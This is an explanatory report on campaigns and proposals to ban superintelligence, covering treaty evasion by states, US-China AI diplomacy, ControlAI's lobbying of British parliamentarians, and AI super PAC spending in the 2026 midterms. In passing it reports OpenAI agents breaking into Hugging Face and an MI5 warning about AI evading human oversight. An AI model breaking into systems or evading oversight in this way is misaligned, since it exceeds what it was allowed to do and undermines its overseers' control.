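The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only after researchers have a record of solving control problems over several years and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak to inspectors, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They also write that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

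### How a country could get around it

A country could hide chips. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood what was at stake. A country could also use small sites. About 1,000 chips, divided among 63 sites with 16 each, could exceed the upper limit in a month if they worked together at full speed. Linking them over the internet would slow them down considerably, and the traffic might reveal them, but a patient state could accept the delay and the risk of detection.

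The falling amount of computation needed for training is a more certain problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years. A training run equivalent to one the treaty bans today would then need no approval, and 16 chips could do it in less than three weeks. The coalition could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which the researchers doubt it could do and think it shouldn't do.

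The research ban is meant to slow this decline, and it is probably the hardest part to enforce. A new algorithm can begin as a few pages of mathematics and a test on a handful of chips. Progress can also come suddenly, and inspectors would have little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress.

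The proposal may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would need to control how models are run as well as how they are trained. The laboratories' disclosures of September 2026 suggest that AI is close to that point or has already passed it. A country could then keep within the training limits and use existing models to search for better algorithms. Preventing that would require monitoring what people ask their models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

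The leading powers could also openly withdraw from the treaty. Because it would let them keep their chips, they could restart large training runs within days. Destroying the chips would give everyone else years of warning, but would also end most of the ordinary AI services that the proposal is meant to protect.

### Two arms-control precedents

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of the three has carried out such a test since. They left underground tests legal, partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

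The same three countries backed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that it killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

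Detection explains much of the difference. Other countries can detect the radioactive material from an explosion in the atmosphere, but a laboratory making biological weapons looks much like one making vaccines. A frontier training run falls between the two. Satellites can easily spot the data centre, but nobody outside can tell what its chips are computing, so a treaty on training would need on-site inspections of the kind the superpowers could not agree on in 1963. AI research is closer to biology, because the same people at the same desks could be doing legal or illegal work. As training became cheaper, more of AI development would resemble biological weapons work, where limits failed.

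The test ban also required less of its members, who could keep improving their weapons underground. A superintelligence treaty would require both leading countries to give up what Trump says will decide who wins. Still, the test ban's members kept to it even though two other nuclear powers ignored it, which is some evidence that an agreement can be worth having without every country. That is less reassuring for superintelligence, because one country outside the agreement might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

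### Where diplomacy stands

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a company may build. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

A year after that appeal, more than 20 national leaders, most of them from Europe, called for binding safeguards on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China supported them, according to Roytburg. On the day of Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a shared framework for managing AI risks and said the leading countries must share information about new dangers, Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. On 23 November, he asked countries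 to develop the framework, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Secretary-General can't impose such proposals.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

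The talks between the US and China matter more, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name could easily lead readers to think the talks are about superintelligence in the campaigners' sense, when they are about AI as a whole.

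Bessent has said the two sides also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be the most useful part, since governments must agree on how to measure a dangerous ability before they can verify a limit on it. The incident channel is less developed. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments can also share only the incidents they know about, and companies don't always notice their own incidents promptly.

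Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The military agreement doesn't limit what companies build, and neither government has described how it would be checked. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules on the day of the meeting. Three days earlier, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. The two leaders plan to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

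The history of nuclear talks gives a modest reason for hope. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. But they had been negotiating about tests for years and had come close to war over Cuba the previous October. The AI talks are much newer, and nothing comparable has frightened both governments. Some groundwork is under way in case something does. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to work out what each could verify about the other's AI, and argues that verification could let them cooperate on a wider range of risks.

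### Company heads who would slow down if others did

The heads of several AI companies say they are in the same position as the countries in the example. Hassabis and Amodei have offered to slow down if others do. Amodei's September essay, which Altman and Musk backed, also asked companies to give independent evaluators complete access. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, called the fears behind the essay overblown.

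Such offers don't yet commit anyone to anything, but they suggest that the companies would not fight a limit that applied equally to all of them. A government could test this by asking each company to state in writing what pace it would accept, which rivals would have to join and what proof it would need. At present the American government seems more likely to discourage such offers. Roytburg reports that Trump, in his reply to Amodei's essay, mentioned his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name.

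American companies also take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Congress could grant an exemption, or set the limit itself so that the companies didn't need an agreement. Either step would solve the problem only among American companies. If the estimate of six months is right, a Chinese rival could catch up about six months into their slowdown, and the sceptics among them would have a good excuse to speed up again. Evaluators with complete access could tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down, but they would have no right to enter DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou unless Beijing let them in.

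## Winning over lawmakers and voters

A national ban and a treaty both need legislators' support, and no legislature has yet passed a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners have gained allies in Britain and the United States in quite different ways. In Britain, ControlAI approached parliamentarians one at a time. In the United States, groups with very different politics have joined in opposing the AI companies, and rival networks of super PACs have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections.

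### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began emailing members in late 2024. Its method has seven steps:

1. Staff email a member who has never heard of them and ask for a meeting.
2. They explain the risk of extinction, in person or online.
3. They ask the member to support a statement of three short paragraphs.
4. ControlAI publishes the member's name, and often a photograph.
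5. Constituents write to members through a tool on ControlAI's website.
6. Supporters call debates and propose amendments, sometimes with ControlAI's advice.
7. A supporter introduces a bill that ControlAI has drafted.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, according to an assessment of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three employees did this work.

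About 48.5% of members who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI later signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 signatories probably signed by email or had made up their minds beforehand. The rate is still high for strangers with an alarming message, but it excludes members who never replied.

Constituents' emails have produced much less. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits these with five to ten signatures, which is at least 1,000 emails per signature. The emails may have also made some members more willing to meet, which this count doesn't include. Letters can work when a vote is near. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would hear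 from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and found that the contacts raised the chance of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points. ControlAI's subscribers have mostly written about a law that was not close to a vote.

Publishing supporters' names probably helps with recruitment, because a cautious lawmaker can see that respectable colleagues have already signed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists former Conservative AI minister Viscount Camrose, two bishops, and several Green MPs. It also lists two politicians who agree on little else, John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party and Sir Desmond Swayne from the right of the Conservatives.

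### What a signature commits a member to

The statement calls for binding regulation, not a ban, and signatories don't promise to vote for any bill. Labour had promised such regulation in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the government's stated policy.

Signatories can therefore want different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, says that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. She also wants the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Both aims are compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but neither requires one. ControlAI also invites the public to write to their MPs to call for legislation on superintelligence "prohibiting its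 development", which goes further than what it asks the MPs to sign.

Support falls as the request becomes more specific. In September, The Next Web reported that 70 UK lawmakers want a ban on superintelligence, compared with more than 125 who back the statement. Eleven MPs co-sponsored Alex Sobel's "kill switch" amendment in March, at most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed the statement. Some of the others may never have been asked to co-sponsor the amendment, so the drop does not prove that they disagreed with it.

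### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author called ControlAI's outreach "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" campaigns they found in recent British politics. Their comparison is not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They disclosed all this and asked readers to look for mistakes.

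The assessment compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns that differed in method, size and subject, looking at recruitment, staffing and the advantages each had at the start. All eight were well known and fairly successful, so the comparison was harder for ControlAI than one with a random selection would have been. Four of the nine campaigns had reasonably similar aims, in that they all asked national politicians to back a specific position. The last two columns of the table are derived from the assessment's own figures.

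| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters a month | Supporters a month for each parliamentary employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| People's Pledge (for an EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature law) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (for a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

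ControlAI does well in both columns, though Zero Hour may have been just as efficient. ControlAI's result is less impressive if only MPs are counted, since it had recruited about 46, or 2.9 a month. Zero Hour recruited its 192 MPs at the same rate, and the People's Pledge gained more than twice as many a month. ControlAI's total looks larger partly because it includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who have less say over British AI law than MPs do.

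These averages also cover very different periods. A campaign usually wins its easiest supporters first, so ControlAI's first 16 months should be compared with Zero Hour's first 16 months, not with Zero Hour's average over more than five years. On the other hand, ControlAI's subject was much newer. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, while most lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of the 2023 extinction statement.

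The assessment also rated ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, the same rating it gave Zero Hour's. That seems generous to ControlAI, because Zero Hour asked members to back a particular bill. The assessment concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Its figures can't show this, because they measure how quickly ControlAI collected names, not how much each name raises the chance of a law or how much that law would reduce the risk.

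### Introducing a bill that will probably fail

ControlAI had already taken a draft bill to the Prime Minister's office and advertised on its website for a parliamentarian to introduce it. Sobel introduced it on 8 September. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays each session for private members' bills, and opponents can often kill one by talking until the time runs out. Pinsent Masons says such bills very rarely become law.

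MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that MPs often introduce bills to draw attention to an issue. A bill lets its sponsor speak in the Commons, gives journalists something to report, and makes ministers state a position. In PoliticsHome, Sobel wrote that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats". He also wants ministers to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

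Failed bills sometimes lead to laws. Friends of the Earth drafted a climate bill that MPs from three parties presented in 2005. It did not pass, but the government announced its own bill 18 months after Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. By then about 200,000 people had written to their MPs, more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign, and the Conservative leader, David Cameron, had taken up the cause, so Labour risked looking slow. Britain's main parties do not yet compete in this way over superintelligence.

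The government has acknowledged the issue without promising a law. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that the AI Security Institute would look for signs of superintelligence and that its findings would inform existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A week later Lord Leong, for the government, told Berger that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Westminster Brief reports that when an MP asked in May where the promised AI bill was, the minister answered that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities plan. By late July a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. In September the government declined to back Sobel's bill, though Figueiredo reported that it was exploring narrower measures.

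ControlAI has mostly spoken to people who do not set government policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 held by all non-industry groups combined. Ministers also discuss investment and government contracts with companies, so many of these meetings may not have been about safety rules. Still, judging by these figures, ControlAI might gain more from a few conversations with ministers than from talking to another hundred backbenchers.

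### The American coalition

American campaigners have tried to unite people who normally oppose each other. Cappelletti reports that in September 2026 Bernie Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser. Bannon had already signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Other allies come from outside the debate about superintelligence. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has campaigned to stop companies building new data centres, mainly because of the water and electricity they use. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem* describes how the group joined 13 others, concerned with child safety, disability rights, technology companies' power and AI safety, in urging five Democrats in Congress to disavow an endorsement from Leading the Future.

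These groups share opponents but want different laws. Food & Water Watch and Sanders want to stop new data centres, while ControlAI opposes a ban on building them. The Pro-Human AI Declaration avoids such disputes by stating only broad principles that nearly everyone in the coalition can accept, but a legislator could endorse it and still vote against any bill that put it into practice.

A detailed bill can lose an ally with every added clause. Someone who wants only the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill also has to accept a pause and a new federal department. The bill's breadth seems to have put off a natural ally, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wanted a more measured approach. As a longtime Republican strategist, he would find it hard to persuade conservatives to support a department proposed by Sanders.

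ControlAI tries to get the benefits of both approaches by asking for a mild commitment first and a ban later. But a member who signed a statement about regulation may object when campaigners cite the signature in support of prison sentences. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" is another compromise. It would be limited to recursive self-improvement, which would give potential allies fewer reasons to refuse.

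The Sanders–Casar bill has supporters inside AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, expected an "existential catastrophe" on the current path. Cappelletti reported that several other current employees had endorsed the bill. Their support carries some weight because they know the technology and could lose their jobs under a ban. But the companies employ thousands of people, and those who endorsed the bill are not a representative sample.

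Like Sobel's bill, the American one is meant to change the debate even if it fails. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress want potential Democratic presidential candidates to treat the ban as a priority, and quotes Sanders as saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Two possible candidates for 2028, the governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, announced their own AI measures that month, but neither was a ban.

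According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress in November. This makes a hearing on the bill more likely, but passing it will still be hard. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January. The bill would normally need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

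### Lobbying and super PACs

Most of the money spent on influencing American AI policy comes from AI companies and their investors. Common Dreams reports that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic hired 234 lobbyists for AI policy in six months, about one for every 2.3 members of Congress. ControlAI, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefing Congress, met 18 members and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months.

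Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a total of $50.9 million on direct lobbying, citing the campaign finance group Issue One. That total probably overstates their spending on AI rules, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby about privacy, competition and many other issues. Anthropic has almost tripled its lobbying budget, to $3.53 million, but it supports some safety laws that other companies oppose.

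The companies' disagreement is more obvious in elections, where two networks of super PACs compete.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards and more transparency |
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, with $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with $1 million |
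| Money raised by June 2026 | Over $100 million | $80 million, by its own count |

Neither network campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The totals come from Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. Much of the difference comes from disclosure rules. Super PACs have to report their donors and cash, while Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First's super PACs, does not have to name its donors.

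Both networks back candidates from both parties, and their adverts often have little to do with AI. Gadget Review describes adverts about immigration, public safety and the cost of living. Such adverts make sense if the aim is to elect an ally or frighten other politicians, but voters learn nothing about AI from them, and a victory doesn't show that voters share the donors' views on it.

#### The New York primary

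The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran on AI safety. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Based on figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks put 42% of all their primary spending into this race. Other estimates of the AI money in the race are as high as $30 million, depending on which allied groups they include.

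Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, The Information reports. Leading the Future could claim a victory, but an awkward one, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his "cues from either of you", Fortune (2026) reported. Public First had outspent its rival by nearly two to one and still lost. With such a small margin, $8 million of hostile advertising may have decided the race, but so may many other things. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

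Both networks did well in the other primaries. A CNBC report republished by Rep. Lieu's office found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These records are weak evidence that the spending helped, because a super PAC can choose candidates who are already likely to win. If it supported 28 people who each had a 90% chance, about 25 would win even if its money had no effect.

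#### The midterm results

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

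The main exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The table shows some of the competitive races that AI groups spent money on, as reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million.

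| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from the same group for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
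| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

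A national swing to the Democrats explains most of these results better than AI policy does. Republicans lost whether their support came from Leading the Future or Public First. Public First's win in Colorado and its loss in Alabama both fit that pattern. The results are good evidence that money from these groups could not save unpopular candidates, but they do little to show that voters were choosing between two kinds of AI regulation.

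Local ballot measures on the same day were more directly about AI. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of the 41 measures, Stan reports. These votes show that many people will oppose the industry when it plans to build near them, but someone can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or water without having any opinion about superintelligence.

### Who pays for the safety movement

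Opponents often say that a few rich people fund the AI safety movement and that it does not speak for the public. The claim about funding is largely accurate. The Future of Life Institute, which received its largest gift from Vitalik Buterin, is PauseAI's largest funder, and Jaan Tallinn is a major donor to MIRI. Because the movement relies on a few large donors, it can grow or shrink when one of them changes his mind.

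Campaigners reply that their opponents also depend on a few donors. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future $50 million, about half of what it had raised by June. Campaigners also point out that the safety movement's donors do not always stand to gain from its success. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so a ban could cost him a lot of money if he still has his shares. Finally, they argue that a rich person paying to publicise an argument about whether people can control superintelligence doesn't make the argument less sound. This last reply is correct, but it doesn't address the complaint about who gets heard. Polls and small donations are better evidence on that question than anything a large donor can provide.

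Anthropic's role raises a different problem, the suspicion of self-interest. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulations that suit it. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes similar criticism and lists about $3.2 million in donations from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic might well benefit from rules that it already follows and that its competitors would find expensive. A ban would give it no such advantage, so this suspicion applies much more to Public First than to ControlAI or MIRI.

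Public First Action was told by Anthropic not to spend the company's donation on elections, according to Sledge. The donation can still help fund campaigns indirectly, by paying for the nonprofit's other work and freeing other donations for campaigns. Those donations are hard to trace. Public First Action says it has raised $80 million, but the public knows the source of little more than Anthropic's $20 million.

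Leading the Future has its own transparency problem. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, it sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. ControlAI's American branch has the same tax status as Public First Action and, like it, need not publish its donors' names. Campaigners who accuse the industry of secrecy would be in a stronger position if they all published their donors' names.

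### What campaigning can take credit for

Campaigns often claim credit for political changes that might have happened anyway because of model releases or accidents. The order of events can rule out some explanations.

| Date | Campaigns and legislators | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to May 2026 | 125 UK parliamentarians sign ControlAI's statement | New frontier models appear regularly; Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability |
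| March 2026 | Sobel proposes the kill switch amendment; Sanders introduces his data centre moratorium | |
| May 2026 | ControlAI completes a draft of its bill | |
| July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Sobel, Sanders and Casar introduce bills to ban superintelligence | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; Amodei calls for a slowdown |

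ControlAI collected its first 125 signatures at least two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot explain them. It doesn't seem to have produced a rush of new signatures either. Reports in late July and September still gave the total as "more than 125", though it could have grown somewhat. The British signatures are therefore the clearest political effect of any campaign in this debate. Staff asked specific people to sign a specific statement, and many who had not supported it before did so after a meeting.

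ControlAI's contribution to Parliament's wider interest is less clear. Lord Hunt thanked the group for its support when he opened a Lords debate in January on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). PauseAI helped an MP prepare for a Commons debate the month before (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But in another Lords debate that January, a speaker quoted a public warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Some members would probably have raised the subject after that warning even if no campaign had contacted them.

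The British bill depended on ControlAI, which drafted it before the incident. The incident may explain why journalists paid attention in September, and Sobel cited it in arguing for the bill. Campaigners' influence on the American bill is harder to separate from other causes. Sanders announced the bill about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but he had already proposed the data centre moratorium in March, and voters were becoming more hostile to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes voters who wanted candidates to protect their jobs, homes and time. ControlAI and similar groups gave Sanders a ready-made proposal, but much of the political demand did not come from them.

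Campaigns for a ban have not yet produced a law.

| Measure | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk management | Passed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency | Passed in 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Transparency | Passed in 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Federal testing | Introduced in September 2025 |
| UK kill switch amendment | Emergency shutdown | Proposed in March 2026 |
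| Data centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Halt to construction | Introduced in March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Emergency shutdown | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Prohibition | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Prohibition and pause | Introduced in September 2026 |

All three laws that passed are milder than a ban, and advocacy groups contributed to at least two of them. The youth group Encode officially sponsored SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. Both laws also had other causes. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, made general-purpose models very hard to leave out. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before he signed SB 53, which suggests that SB 53 became law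 because it demanded less.

This record does not show that asking for a ban is a mistake. The bills to prohibit superintelligence are only three months old, whereas the Climate Change Act took three and a half years. A radical proposal can also make a moderate one easier to pass, and the narrower measures the British government is now exploring may turn out to be an example. Crediting campaigners for those measures would require evidence of what ministers would have done without pressure from campaigners, such as records of ministers' discussions.

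ControlAI could measure the effect of its own briefings more directly. More than a thousand members of the two Houses have not signed its statement. Staff could invite a randomly chosen half of them this spring and the rest in the autumn, then compare how many in each group signed, spoke in debates or supported amendments over the summer. Including members who ignored the invitation would show the effect of the outreach across Parliament, not just among those willing to listen. A new incident or model release would affect both halves, so staff would not mistake its effect for that of a briefing.
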